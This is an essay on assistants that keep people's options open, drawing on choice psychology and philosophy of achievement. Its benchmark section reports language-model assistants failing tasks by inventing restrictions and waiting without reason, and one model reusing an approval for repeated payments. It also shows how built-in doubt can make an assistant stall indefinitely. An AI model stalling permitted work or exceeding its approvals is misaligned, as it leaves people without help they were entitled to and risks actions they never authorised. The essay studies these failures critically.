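A designer could use a similar calculation to decide whether the first question is worth asking. Suppose 1% of orders are mistakes, a mistake wastes ten hours of work, and a question takes the person one minute. The question saves six minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If she could undo the mistake in five minutes, the question would save only three seconds, and she would be better off without it. If the assistant asks about trivial steps so often that she starts agreeing without reading and catches only one mistake in ten, even the question about ten hours of work saves only 36 seconds,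 less than the minute it takes.

### False confidence and permanent doubt

Everything above depends on the assistant's model of the person. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, even a slightly wrong estimate of what someone wants can make the assistant's help directly harmful. The right goal may also be missing from the list of candidates, as in the grid that Du and colleagues used.

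A belief threshold doesn't protect against a goal that is missing from the assistant's list. Suppose the sculptor wants a bear, which isn't on the list, and each of her early cuts fits a horse twice as well as any other listed result. If the assistant starts out believing each listed result is equally likely, it is 98.5% sure of the horse after eight cuts. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the goals it knows about, so the wrong goal that best fits her cuts ends up with nearly all the probability.

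The assistant's model of how people choose can also be wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations of people who are still learning which choices pay off. They did better with an assistant that accounted for this learning than they did alone. An assistant that assumed they already knew which choices pay off could do worse than no assistant. A beginner's first choices are weak evidence of what she will want once she has tried a few things, so an assistant should not treat them as fixed preferences.

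A cautious designer might reserve some belief for goals that aren't on the list. If that share stays at 5% whatever the sculptor does or says, the assistant can never be more than 95% sure that she wants the horse. It still carves when she asks if its discount factor is 0.9, but never does if the factor is 0.99. The same happens if the assistant always allows a 5% chance that somebody has forged her messages, because no answer she could send would lower that chance. Guarding against false confidence can therefore easily make an assistant stall forever, even when, as here, it has no reward for keeping options open.

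The uncut block scores well because the assistant assigns each goal a capability of 0.99. That figure is correct only if she can still get what she wants while the assistant holds back. If she can carve the horse herself, the score is accurate and she loses only the assistant's help. If she depends on the assistant to carve it, her capability is actually zero and the assistant's calculation is wrong. A designer who only approximates the measure could easily miss this error.

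Heitzig and Potham also mention that the assistant could unlearn what it believes, and that adjusting its rates of learning and unlearning would move it between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant. Some unlearning is sensible because people change their minds, but it also makes instructions expire. Suppose the sculptor's order leaves the assistant 99% sure, and its belief then drifts back towards an even spread by 1% of the gap at each step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant has to act within one step, or its confidence will fall below the threshold and it will need to ask again. With a drift of 0.1%, the order lasts twelve steps. For a statue that takes months, the designer would have to make the drift much slower or count each day of carving as a renewed instruction.

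### Assistants that wait for no good reason

Most assistants in use today are large language models, and their developers don't program an explicit belief about the user's goals into them. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six of these models follow up on things a person has left unfinished. None was trained for the test to maximise empowerment, so the results show that an assistant can stall without an empowerment objective, but not what effect such an objective would have.

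The benchmark has eight simulated lives of 60 days, each with 24 problems to notice and handle, such as an insurer that reports a premium as unpaid when the bank has a receipt. An assistant succeeds if it resolves the problem or protects a choice that the user would otherwise lose. It may make enquiries, but final commitments need approval. Each system went through every life three times:

| System | Problems handled successfully | Share of classified failures due to restrictions it invented |
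|---|---|---|
| Astra | 61.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek | 48.3% | 20.6% |
| Fable | 36.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen | 35.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemini | 30.7% | 9.3% |
| Grok | 23.6% | 22.3% |

Astra ran in a different software set-up from the other five, so its lead may not be due to the model alone. Across all six, invented restrictions accounted for 18.9% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues classified, or about one problem in ten overall. Missing or poorly combined information (30.2%) and failing to take or adjust an available action (21.3%) were more common causes.

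In one case, Qwen's request for a rent review on day 19 was rejected because its evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to try again when that record arrived. On day 24 it was still waiting, although the rejection had never mentioned such a record. Qwen was hedging in that it held back because it was unsure, but no new information was coming and it had stopped looking for any.

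In these simulations, waiting often destroyed the option the assistant was supposed to protect. DeepSeek detected the same conflict in a pension record in all three runs. In two of them, it took a reversible step that preserved the person's service history. In the third, it waited for another record and never acted. An assistant that is unsure of the right answer can therefore still do something useful, just as Alice's robot could make the crust.

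Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when an assistant confuses asking with committing. They gave a Qwen model a false note forbidding contact with the people involved in a problem. With this note, the model made a permitted enquiry in 5 of 60 trials. When they corrected the note to allow questions but not commitments, it did so in all 60. The model still obeyed genuine bans on contact, with no attempts to break them in 360 trials.

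Some systems also made the opposite error and tried to repeat actions they had already completed. In one run, Gemini carried out an approved action on day 6, learned on day 7 that it had worked, and then tried to reuse the same approval on days 7, 9 and 13. The simulation rejected such repeats, but a real bank might have made the payment each time.

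## Whether people are less satisfied with decisions they can reverse

The earlier calculations assumed that being able to undo a choice has no downside. Being able to exchange a finished horse for an owl would never leave the sculptor worse off, as long as it didn't change how much she liked the horse. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether being able to exchange a thing changes how much people like it.

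### The photography course

Gilbert and Ebert offered Harvard students a free course in black-and-white photography, and 64 joined. Each student took 12 photographs of things that mattered to them at the university, printed two, and rated on a 17-point scale how much they preferred one to the other. The experimenter then asked them to give up one print, supposedly as a sample of student work for the project's headquarters in England.

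She told some randomly chosen students that they could change their minds. The print they gave up would stay at the university for five days, and she would phone on the fourth to ask if they wanted to swap. She told the others that the print they gave up was leaving immediately and their choice was final. In both groups, some students only predicted how they would feel about the prints four days later. The rest rated their preference again by e-mail, on average about 3 days and 11 days after the session.

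The 25 students in the analysis who lived with their choice showed a greater increase in preference for the print they had kept when the choice was final (p = 0.03). The correlation between whether the choice was final and the change in preference was 0.45, which is large for a psychology experiment. The 30 students who made predictions expected no difference between final and reversible choices.

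By the second e-mail, nobody could swap any more. The gap was still almost as wide, but no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The students who had been free to swap didn't seem to notice any disadvantage. They had thought about their prints roughly as much as the others and were about as content with the arrangement.

Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert excluded that student from the analysis. The comparison therefore measures how much the chance to swap reduces satisfaction among people who don't use it, but not how much it benefits those who do.

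Gilbert and Ebert point out another weakness in the design. The students knew before choosing whether they could swap later, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. Reversibility can change what people pick. *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets* reports an experiment with an imaginary condominium purchase, in which people who could revise their choices selected more extras and spent more in total.

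### Posters, and which arrangement people want

A second experiment removed this problem. Sixty Harvard students ranked nine art posters, and the experimenter offered each student a copy of either their third or fourth choice. She waited until they had picked one to tell them whether they could exchange it during the next month. Then 29 of the students wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked the posters again, while the other 31 predicted how they would rank them.

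Students whose choice was final moved their poster up the ranking (p = 0.04), but students who could exchange it did not (p = 0.76). The difference between the two groups was barely significant, with a correlation of 0.37. Again, the students who made predictions expected no change in either case.

Telling people whether they can reverse a choice only after they have made it also answers a common objection to experiments on choice and liking. Someone who takes the fourth-ranked poster over the third probably liked it more than their ranking showed, so it may rise in a second ranking even if choosing it didn't change how much they liked it. But this would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain the difference between them.

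Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. The version with exchanges was preferred by 66%, and 84% thought the average student would prefer it.

The evidence is uneven for the three claims that people often combine when they describe these results: that we insist on keeping our options open, that doing so makes us less happy, and that we do it because we don't realise this.

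The evidence here that people like a reversible outcome less comes from 54 students in two experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation, calculated for this report from the published figures, runs from 0.06 to 0.72 for the photographs and from just above 0 to 0.65 for the posters. These intervals are so wide that the effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

The evidence that people fail to predict this is weaker. Gilbert and Ebert tested the predictions and the experiences separately, and finding an effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. About 30 people made predictions in each experiment, so Gilbert and Ebert could easily have missed a modest expectation in the right direction. In the photography course, they also didn't randomly assign students to the predicting and experiencing groups.

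The finding that people choose reversibility anyway has the largest sample and the clearest result, although a third of the 89 students preferred a final choice. But the students were only imagining the choice and gave up nothing by making it, and Gilbert and Ebert didn't ask them how satisfied they expected to be. Some may have suspected that they would like an exchangeable poster slightly less and still wanted to be able to exchange it.

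### Making the best of a settled outcome

Gilbert and Ebert's own explanation is that people first try to change what they don't like, and start to see it in a better light only when they can't. They quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that people "accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation". A driver who can't return a tiny sports car may decide that it feels like a space capsule, while one who can return it keeps checking whether it is too small.

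In three studies reported in *Reversible decisions* (2013), Bullens, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and her colleagues looked for this process by measuring how readily people thought of good and bad aspects of each alternative after a choice. After a final decision, the good points of the chosen alternative and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily. After a reversible decision, people tended to think more easily of the chosen alternative's bad points and the rejected one's good points, which would make them doubt their choice.

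Recent tests of the broader idea that choosing something makes people like it more have had mixed results. *Does choice change preferences* reports no such effect in a large preregistered online experiment in which people chose between monetary lotteries. Lotteries are a hard case, though, because a sum of money and a probability leave little to reinterpret, whereas the owner of a photograph can find something new to like in it.

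Cognitive dissonance theory also holds that people who agree to act against their opinions then shift those opinions to match. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, discuss the largest attempt so far to replicate this effect, a joint study by many laboratories that did not find it. Neither the original finding nor the failed replication is about reversibility, but the failure makes it risky to rely on rationalization as the explanation just because it belongs to an old and famous theory.

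### Rejected alternatives that stay in mind

An earlier paper, *Keeping one's options open* (Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster, 2011), builds on research showing that thoughts about a goal tend to stay active until the person reaches it and then fade. If a reversible decision counts as unfinished, thoughts about it should stay active too, and the first study found that they did. In the second, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory to spare and felt more regret.

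This explanation doesn't require people to talk themselves into liking something. It could also hold when the choice was excellent, because an unfinished decision takes up attention either way. Five further studies by the group, in *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014), suggest that reversible decisions also make people relatively more concerned with avoiding losses than with making gains.

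*Spoilt for choice* (Hafner, White and Handley, 2012) examined one kind of lingering thought, the comparison with what might have been. Participants chose a drawing implement, some of them expecting to be able to change it later, then drew with it and rated it. Some gave their ratings while doing a second task. A busy person has less capacity to imagine how another implement would have drawn, so if such comparisons cause the dissatisfaction, keeping people busy should remove it.

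Hafner's thesis, *Investigating the Role of Counterfactual Thinking in the Excess Choice Effect* (2013), reports this pattern for a related problem, choosing from a very large selection. The size of the selection made no difference to satisfaction when people were busy, when they had a good outcome, or after time had passed. Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, also propose that imagined alternatives and anticipated regret link reversibility to satisfaction.

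FitzGibbon, Putt and colleagues (2024) report in *Experience of regret is unaffected by concurrent working memory load* that people feel regret just as much when their working memory is busy. Regret is the clearest case of comparing what happened with what might have been, so a second task may not prevent that comparison as reliably as Hafner's reasoning assumes.

### Feeling that a choice is closed

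A choice can be final without feeling final. In *Turning the Page*, Gu, Botti and Faro (2013) use the term "choice closure" for the process by which someone comes to see a decision as over. They produced closure with small physical acts after a difficult choice, such as covering the rejected alternatives or turning a page on them, and people were then more satisfied with what they had picked. Covering a list doesn't change what a person can still do, so people may be able to get some of the benefit of a final decision while keeping their options.

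Leaving a choice open can make a person happier with it. In seven later studies, *Seeking and Avoiding Choice Closure to Enhance Outcome Satisfaction* (Gu, Botti and Faro, 2018) found that closure raised satisfaction when the chosen item was worse than the alternative. When the chosen item was better, people were more satisfied if they went on comparing, presumably because this kept reminding them that they had chosen the better item. People expected the opposite in both cases, and wanted to keep a bad choice open and close a good one. This supports the claim that people predict these feelings poorly, with far more evidence than the first forecasts provided.

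These explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't separate them well. Someone who keeps thinking about a rejected poster is likely to compare it with the one they chose, and will find it harder to consider the decision settled.

### How well the effect holds up

Hafner and colleagues write that the ability to reverse a choice is "sometimes" associated with lower satisfaction. This fits the evidence better than the stronger claim in a 2016 review by Bullens and van Harreveld. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* says research has "unequivocally" shown that reversible decisions lead to less satisfaction and more regret, but Bullens's 2013 thesis, *Having second thoughts*, said that very few studies had examined the question.

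One reason to prefer "sometimes" is an older experiment that Gilbert and Ebert cite. Frey, Kumpf and colleagues (1984), in *Re-evaluation of decision alternatives dependent upon the reversibility of a decision*, had 183 German school pupils rate eight paperbacks on a scale from 0 to 135. The pupils then chose between the two they had rated third and fourth. Some could exchange the book within three days and others could not. Different pupils rated the books again after different delays. The table gives the number of points by which the chosen book gained on the rejected one:

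| Time since the choice | Exchange possible | Exchange impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 3 minutes | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 minutes | 14.6 | 9.7 |
| 30 minutes | 3.0 | 29.7 |

Averaged over all four delays, reversibility made almost no difference. The reversible choice did better for the first ten minutes, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported the opposite of the familiar finding. The change in direction at 30 minutes is large, but it depends on two groups of fewer than 25 pupils each. These pupils also knew before choosing whether they could exchange the book, as in the photography course.

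At 30 minutes, when exchange was impossible, the chosen book had gained 9.1 points and the rejected one had lost 20.6. When exchange was possible, the changes were 1.6 and 1.5. So most of the gap came from pupils thinking less of the book they couldn't have, and a smaller part from liking their own book more. The photography study can't separate these two effects because it measured only how much students preferred one print to the other, and a stronger preference doesn't necessarily mean they enjoyed their own print more.

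How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes an experiment by Walster in which people chose between jobs. After 15 minutes they found the chosen job more attractive than before, but after 90 minutes the change was gone. Gilbert and Ebert's eleven-day result suggests that the effect can last longer, with a p-value of 0.06.

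The type of choice may matter too. *Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) reports two studies in which the chance to reverse a decision lowered satisfaction when people chose by quality, and lowered it less when they chose by taste. This is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, since choosing a favourite photograph or poster seems to be a matter of taste.

Being able to reverse a choice can probably make people like what they chose less, at least for a while. Researchers in several countries have reported this effect or built on it, and the poster experiment is well designed for its size. The usual size of the effect is unknown, as is the share of everyday decisions it applies to.

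### When the chance to undo a mistake is worth more

The people in these experiments were mostly students or school pupils choosing a print, a poster, a paperback or a pen, so none of them could have made a serious mistake. Gilbert and Ebert accept that people who must choose a home, a job or a spouse with little information may well end up happier if they can choose again. They add that people can enjoy just knowing that they could change their minds.

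They do offer one hint about a higher-stakes decision, marriage. As divorce became easier in the United States, average satisfaction fell among couples who stayed married, even though it should have risen as the unhappiest couples left. The psychologist David Myers suggested that marriage may have become less satisfying because it was now easier to reverse. This is weak evidence, since much else about marriage changed over the same decades. It also leaves out the people who escaped a miserable marriage, just as the photography analysis left out the student who swapped.

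As our own illustration, suppose that one person in thirteen reverses their decision, roughly the rate in the photography course, and that the other twelve each like their choice a little less because they could reverse it. On average, the option to reverse is worth having if the person who uses it gains more than twelve times what each of the others loses. This seems unlikely for two photographs that the owner likes about equally, but someone whose job is making them ill would easily gain that much by leaving.

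The result is similar for the sculptor choosing between marble and clay. With a 2% yearly chance that her tastes would change for good, clay was the better choice if she would enjoy it at least 68% as much as marble. The experiments suggest that she might enjoy a clay horse less because she could still remake it. In the 1984 study, pupils rated their chosen book about 7.5 points lower at 30 minutes when they could exchange it, a drop of about 6% of the scale. If being able to remake the horse reduced her enjoyment by 6%, marble would be the better choice only if the yearly chance of a lasting change in her tastes were below about 0.27%. A book rating after half an hour is a very rough guide to decades with a statue, but the loss would have to be much bigger than this to make marble the better choice in most cases.

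### What this means for an assistant

In the photography course, students who could swap prints had two possible outcomes, which is 1 bit of empowerment, and students who couldn't had 0 bits. But the students who could swap liked their prints less. An assistant that maximises empowerment would always have given students the option to swap, even those who were better off without it.

Gilbert and Ebert's experiments did not directly test stalling or blocking, since every participant had already chosen without being blocked. A sculptor whose assistant won't hold the marble has no finished horse to grow fond of, so she loses only what earlier sections calculated for delay. The experiments are therefore not evidence that an assistant harms people by making them wait before they commit.

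These findings are more relevant to what an assistant does after the person has decided. An assistant that asks every few days whether she still wants the horse, or sends her pictures of owls, will probably keep the decision unfinished in her mind. It could keep the exchange available but stop mentioning it. That this would avoid the loss of liking is a guess, because everyone in Gilbert and Ebert's experiments who could exchange something knew they could, but the work on choice closure gives some reason for hope. The assistant should still tell her once that she can make an exchange, and by when, so that she can use the option if she wants to.

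Repeated questions could also leave her worse off if they persuade her to switch. Kirkebøen, who has studied regret after people change their minds, told Science Norway that reversing a decision seems to have a downside even when the outcome is good. He suggests that people who switch have a specific alternative to regret losing, their first choice. So when her choice was already fine, the best outcome of an assistant asking about it again is that she ignores the question.

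These findings don't entitle an assistant to close people's options to make them happier. Two-thirds of the students wanted the chance to exchange their poster, and an assistant that threw away the receipt for someone's coat to help her love it would override a reasonable wish for a small and uncertain gain. But the other third of the students preferred a final choice. An assistant can ask which a person wants, and help her commit if she wants the choice to be final.

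## What keeping options open costs people in pursuing their goals

In Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment, people could keep the chance to exchange a poster without giving anything up, but many options need upkeep. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) describes a student torn between programming and poetry who has to keep taking classes in both and so becomes an expert in neither. If people already put too much time and effort into this kind of upkeep, an assistant rewarded for keeping options open would encourage a harmful habit, while one that knew their goals could help them break it.

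### Doors that shrink

Shin and Ariely gave 157 people a computer game with three doors and 100 mouse clicks. Clicking on a door opened a room but paid nothing. Each click inside a room paid a random sum, which averaged 3 cents in every room, though the players didn't know this. In one version, all three doors stayed available throughout the game. In the other, every click shrank the doors of the two rooms the player wasn't in, and a door left unvisited for 15 clicks disappeared permanently. A single click restored a shrinking door to full size.

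Players switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when they could vanish. Because all the rooms paid the same, the best plan was to pick one and stay. Compared with that plan, players gave up 8% of their earnings with permanent doors and 14% with vanishing ones.

An assistant that maximised the number of rooms a player could still enter would do no better. Keeping all three doors open until the last click takes at least 15 clicks on doors, compared with one for a player who picks a room and stays, so it also costs 14% of the earnings. (This calculation is original.)

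Some switching was reasonable, since players had to find out what each room paid. In a second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks, some players had a full practice round first and others learned in advance that the rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched less than players who had neither advantage, but vanishing doors still led to more switching than permanent ones. Players stopped visiting their least favoured room at about click 27 when doors could vanish, compared with click 10 when they were permanent. Each of the six groups had only about 17 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of information on the extra switching caused by vanishing doors.

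A third experiment added a fee of 3 cents per switch, which reduced switching only slightly (p = 0.066) and did not remove the effect of vanishing doors. Shin and Ariely say the fee doubled the cost of a switch, but their payoff table lists an average of 10 cents per click for this experiment. If the table is right, the fee raised that cost by less than a third.

In the fourth experiment, some players could bring back a door after it had vanished. The rooms now paid different amounts, averaging 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents.

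| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.1 |
| Vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Vanish, but return for free | 10.4 |
| Vanish, but return for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| Vanish, but return for 30 cents | 12.1 |

Players switched rooms significantly more to stop doors from vanishing than they did when doors were permanent (p = 0.016), even though a door that returned for free was just as useful. Shin and Ariely conclude that people keep options open more because they dislike seeing them disappear than because they value the flexibility. Empowerment doesn't include this dislike. It is the same for both kinds of door, because the player can enter any room with the next click. An empowerment-based assistant would therefore have no reason to keep the returning doors from vanishing, and could save the player some clicks. It would make the excess switching worse only when players could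 really lose access to a room.

### More doors and more players

Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, repeated the game with nine doors and 300 clicks. Players again switched more when doors could vanish. When all the rooms gave the same average reward, players typically still had four to six doors at the end. When some rooms gave rewards five times as large as others, they kept only one to three. Each group had only eight people, but the result suggests that people can give up an option once they see that it is worse.

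*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) reports a much larger test, in which 700 people chose repeatedly among six buttons that paid points. A counter beside each button showed when it would expire. In the simplest version, where average payoffs never changed, people with permanent buttons picked one of the best two in 96% of their last few choices in one experiment and 93% in another. When buttons could expire, both figures fell to 82%.

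Some of this drop comes from the task itself, since a good button may expire before anyone discovers it. Navarro and colleagues therefore compared people with a standard learning program, which also did worse when buttons could expire. The program closely matched human choices when buttons were permanent. When buttons could expire, people chose worse than the program and ended with three or four buttons, while the program ended with one or two. People kept fewer buttons with practice over three games, but never as few as the program.

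Navarro and colleagues suggest that this may be a sensible habit for people who know they can't plan very far ahead. People also adapt it to their surroundings. *Foraging for alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) found that participants kept more options alive when rewards shrank with use than when rewards were stable or grew. There is good evidence that people give up too much to keep options open in short games with small stakes, but it is less clear that they do so in real life, where careers and relationships can go bad.

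### Backup plans and effort

A fallback can be costly even if it takes no upkeep. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, asked people to unscramble sentences for a small reward. Before starting, some had to think about what they would do if they didn't earn it, such as finding free food elsewhere on campus. The table shows the average number of sentences they solved:

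| Reward for doing well | With a backup plan | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A snack | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| Skipping a five-minute task (repeat) | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| One dollar | 2.38 | 3.32 |

Tiredness from planning doesn't seem to be the reason. In the third study, people who listed things they could do with five spare minutes solved 7.12 sentences, almost as many as those who went straight to the task.

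Shin and Milkman propose that a fallback makes failure less painful, so people want success less. In the last study, participants with a backup plan reported wanting the dollar less, and this accounted for part of the difference in performance. But participants answered that question after the task, so some may have played down their interest because they had done badly.

The evidence for the effect is also weaker than four successful experiments in a row suggest. Shin and Milkman report six comparisons between people with a backup plan and people without one. Four of the six p-values, recalculated from the published statistics, fall between 0.03 and 0.05. If the effect were large enough for these experiments to detect reliably, more of the p-values should be well below 0.03.

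Shin and Milkman limit their claim to goals that depend on effort. A backup plan should do little harm when the outcome is mostly chance, because it can't affect luck. They also distinguish a backup plan from a second route to the same goal, which made people more committed to the goal in an additional study. An assistant can therefore add options without weakening someone's effort if the options lead to what she already wants.

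### Letting a coin decide

These experiments are too small in scale to show whether people wait too long before leaving a job or a partner. Levitt (2021) studied this question in *Heads or Tails* using coin tosses. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), he invited people who couldn't make a decision, on matters ranging from divorce to hair colour, to toss a virtual coin on his website.

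People who made a change were happier months later than people who didn't. This alone is weak evidence that the change made them happier, since those with the best prospects may have been the most willing to change. The coin toss avoids this problem because chance decided which advice each person received. On important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change, and six months later they were happier and more satisfied with their decision than people whose coin came up for staying.

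The coin toss doesn't correct for who chose to take part. Everyone in the study was undecided and willing to consult a coin, and someone content in a job had no reason to toss one. The results therefore apply to people already close to a change, not to people in general. They also rely on participants' later reports about themselves.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices, but the investment rule from earlier suggests another possibility. An investor who follows it is undecided only when a project is worth much more than it costs. If many such investors tossed coins to decide whether to build, those who built would soon be collecting rent, while those who waited would hold an equally valuable option with no income yet. In a survey six months later, the builders would look better off, although neither group had made a mistake. Undecided people could be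 happier after a change for the same reason.

Neither reading gives an assistant a reason to push undecided people towards delay, because Levitt's implies that the people who waited should have acted sooner, and the other implies that acting was just as good as waiting.

### Progress, attainment and letting go

Evidence about finishing goals comes mostly from surveys. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* (Klug and Maier, 2015) combined 108 samples from 85 studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between success in pursuing goals and subjective wellbeing, or how happy and satisfied people say they are. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation in wellbeing associated with goal success, about 18%.

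The association was stronger for progress towards a goal than for attaining it. This doesn't excuse an assistant that delays the last step after the person has made most of her progress, because the delay stops her progress too. The studies compare people who were making progress with people who weren't, so they don't show that someone kept just short of her goal stays as happy as she was on the way there.

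The correlation also doesn't show that progress causes happiness. Happy people may get more done, or may rate the same work more generously. *What constitutes successful goal pursuit* (2023) notes that most research on personal goals relies on people's own judgement of their progress, so a good mood could raise both the progress and the happiness they report. Results also vary between studies. Pomaki, Karoly and Maes, in *Linking Goal Progress to Subjective Well-Being at Work*, followed 172 nurses over time and found no direct link between progress on work goals and wellbeing at work.

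People's commitment to their goals also seems to matter. Brunstein (1993) asked 88 students about their goals and wellbeing four times over a semester. The students' commitment affected how far the attainability of their goals accounted for changes in their wellbeing, and progress toward the goals helped explain this effect. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power doesn't include commitment.

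Giving up a goal can also be good for people. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues found that people who can let go of unattainable goals and take up new ones tend to report higher wellbeing. This evidence is largely correlational too, but it fits the door game, where players paid to keep rooms they had little use for. Individual power handles this case fairly well. With an exponent of 2, a goal that someone has a 10% chance of reaching counts for a hundredth as much as a certain one, so the assistant has little reason to keep the person attached to it.

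### What a fallback has to be worth

Shin and Milkman measured what a backup plan costs, but not what it is worth to someone who fails and needs it. An original calculation can combine the two. Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 1, and that a fallback is available only to someone who has planned it in advance. Suppose also that planning it lowers the chance of success by the same proportion as it lowered performance in the experiments, which was 6% in the snack study and 28% in the dollar study. The fallback is then worth planning if its value is at least:

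| Chance of success without a fallback | If planning costs 6% | If planning costs 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.84 |

A person with a 50% chance of reaching her goal should plan a fallback even if it is fairly poor, but if she is almost certain to succeed, only a good fallback is worth planning. Maximising empowerment always means planning a fallback, because the fallback adds a possible outcome and empowerment doesn't measure how hard she will try for her original goal.

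Delaying a fallback can make it less of a hindrance to the main goal. If she could still arrange the fallback after failing, she would lose nothing by waiting until then. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin similarly recommends first doing everything possible for the main goal.

An assistant could also prepare the fallback itself. In Shin and Milkman's second study, one group read about easy ways to save five minutes without having to think of any. They solved 7.18 sentences, compared with 7.23 for people who had no fallback in mind and 6.67 for people who had planned their own. Shin and Milkman caution that this wasn't an exact test of plans made by someone else, and the groups had only about 40 people each. Still, the result suggests that an assistant could look into other jobs while a person prepares for the interview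 she cares about, and tell her about them only if she needs them.

This works only for options that someone else can maintain. An assistant can renew a professional licence before it lapses, but it can't attend the programming student's poetry classes for him. If it persuades him to keep both subjects open, he has less time for the one he wants to finish.

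## Finished projects and committed lives

The student who can't choose between programming and poetry may miss out on jobs, but philosophers disagree about whether never finishing anything also makes his life worse in itself. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, asked the more basic question of what a person needs in order to have any use for options.

### Reasons to have a future

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of Williams's work tries to show how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life-projects. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he observes that most desires depend on the person being alive. Someone may want a warm flat and healthy teeth in ten years, but only if she is still alive to need them. A categorical desire doesn't depend on that condition. Wanting to finish a symphony, for example, gives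 her a reason to stay alive so that she can finish it.

The essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has been 42 for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she is bored and cold. She refuses another dose and dies. She has more options than anyone else alive, since another dose would give her centuries more, but they are worth nothing to her because she has no categorical desires left.

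Williams concluded that immortality would eventually bore anyone. Gorman thinks that even the best version of the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The point about options still holds under this weaker conclusion, because it requires only that one person like Elina Makropulos be possible.

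In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams adds the idea of a ground project. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* describes a ground project as closely tied to a person's existence, giving her life meaning and carrying her into the future. It may conflict radically with morality, but it needn't be selfish and may even require self-sacrifice. Williams was arguing against moral theories that require people to act impartially at all times. He thought it could be unreasonable to ask someone to give up, for the good of the world, what gives her an interest in being in it.

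The argument also counts against treating a ground project as one option among many. If an assistant rules out any one of the sculptor's five results, she loses 0.32 bits. But suppose the horse is her ground project. Without it, she may not care about carving the lion or the owl either, so the four remaining options could be worth much less to her than four-fifths of the original five. Weighting each goal by how likely she is to want it, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, solves only part of this problem, because it gives the horse a high weight but leaves the weights of the other goals unchanged when the horse is gone.

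Williams thought that most people live for a network of projects and relationships, and that a person can lose one of them and still want to go on. His argument supports the value of having a project more than the value of completing it. Someone whose ground project is a friendship, or a fairer society, may never complete it, and someone who does complete her only ground project may be left in the same position as Elina Makropulos. A different argument is needed to explain why completion matters.

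### Whether achieving a goal is good in itself

Hedonists think that a person's welfare, or how well her life goes for her, depends only on how her life feels from the inside. As *The Elements of Well-Being* explains, they therefore deny that the failure of a life project lowers welfare in itself. Whether she believes she has succeeded can still affect how her life feels. One of the paper's examples is the project of finding out how and why a small child disappeared. If an investigator dies happy but convinced of the wrong answer, hedonists would say her life went as well as if she had been right.

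Keller (2004) uses the name "Instrumental View" for theories on which achieving a goal benefits a person only if its object would have been good for her even if it weren't her goal. A hedonist who holds this view would say that achieving the goal of living happily is good for her, but achieving the goal of eating a bowlful of gravel isn't. Other theories count achieving a goal as a benefit in itself, but only if the goal is rational or worthwhile. Keller defends an unrestricted view: achieving any goal makes a person's life better in one respect, even if the goal is crazy, self-destructive or immoral. On this view, the person who eats the gravel is better off in that she achieved her goal, but worse off overall.

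Unlike empowerment, this view can distinguish a finished horse from rubble. The sculptor's goal was to make a horse, not rubble, so only the horse adds to her welfare. It continues to do so after her options are gone.

One objection is that if any achieved goal counts, a person could improve her life by resolving to blink and then blinking. Keller could reply that such a success counts for very little, but then something besides success has to determine how much each goal counts. One candidate is how far the person identifies with the goal. On Raibley's theory in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), it is good for people to realize the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. That includes a book someone has cared about for years but excludes a passing wish to blink. Raibley acknowledges objections to this approach, including that a person's values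 may not fit their physical and emotional needs.

Difficulty is another candidate for what makes achievements valuable. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a product. Bradford argues that the product's value can't account for the whole value of the achievement, even if the product is a cure for cancer. On this view, difficulty has value because overcoming it exercises the will, which Bradford considers a characteristic human capacity.

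On this account, how an assistant helps matters. If it writes the last chapter of someone's book, she gets the product but loses part of the achievement, whereas she would still do the hard part herself if it only checked her footnotes. The coding assistant that wrote the predictable lines and stopped at the programmer's decisions left the hard part to the programmer in roughly the same way.

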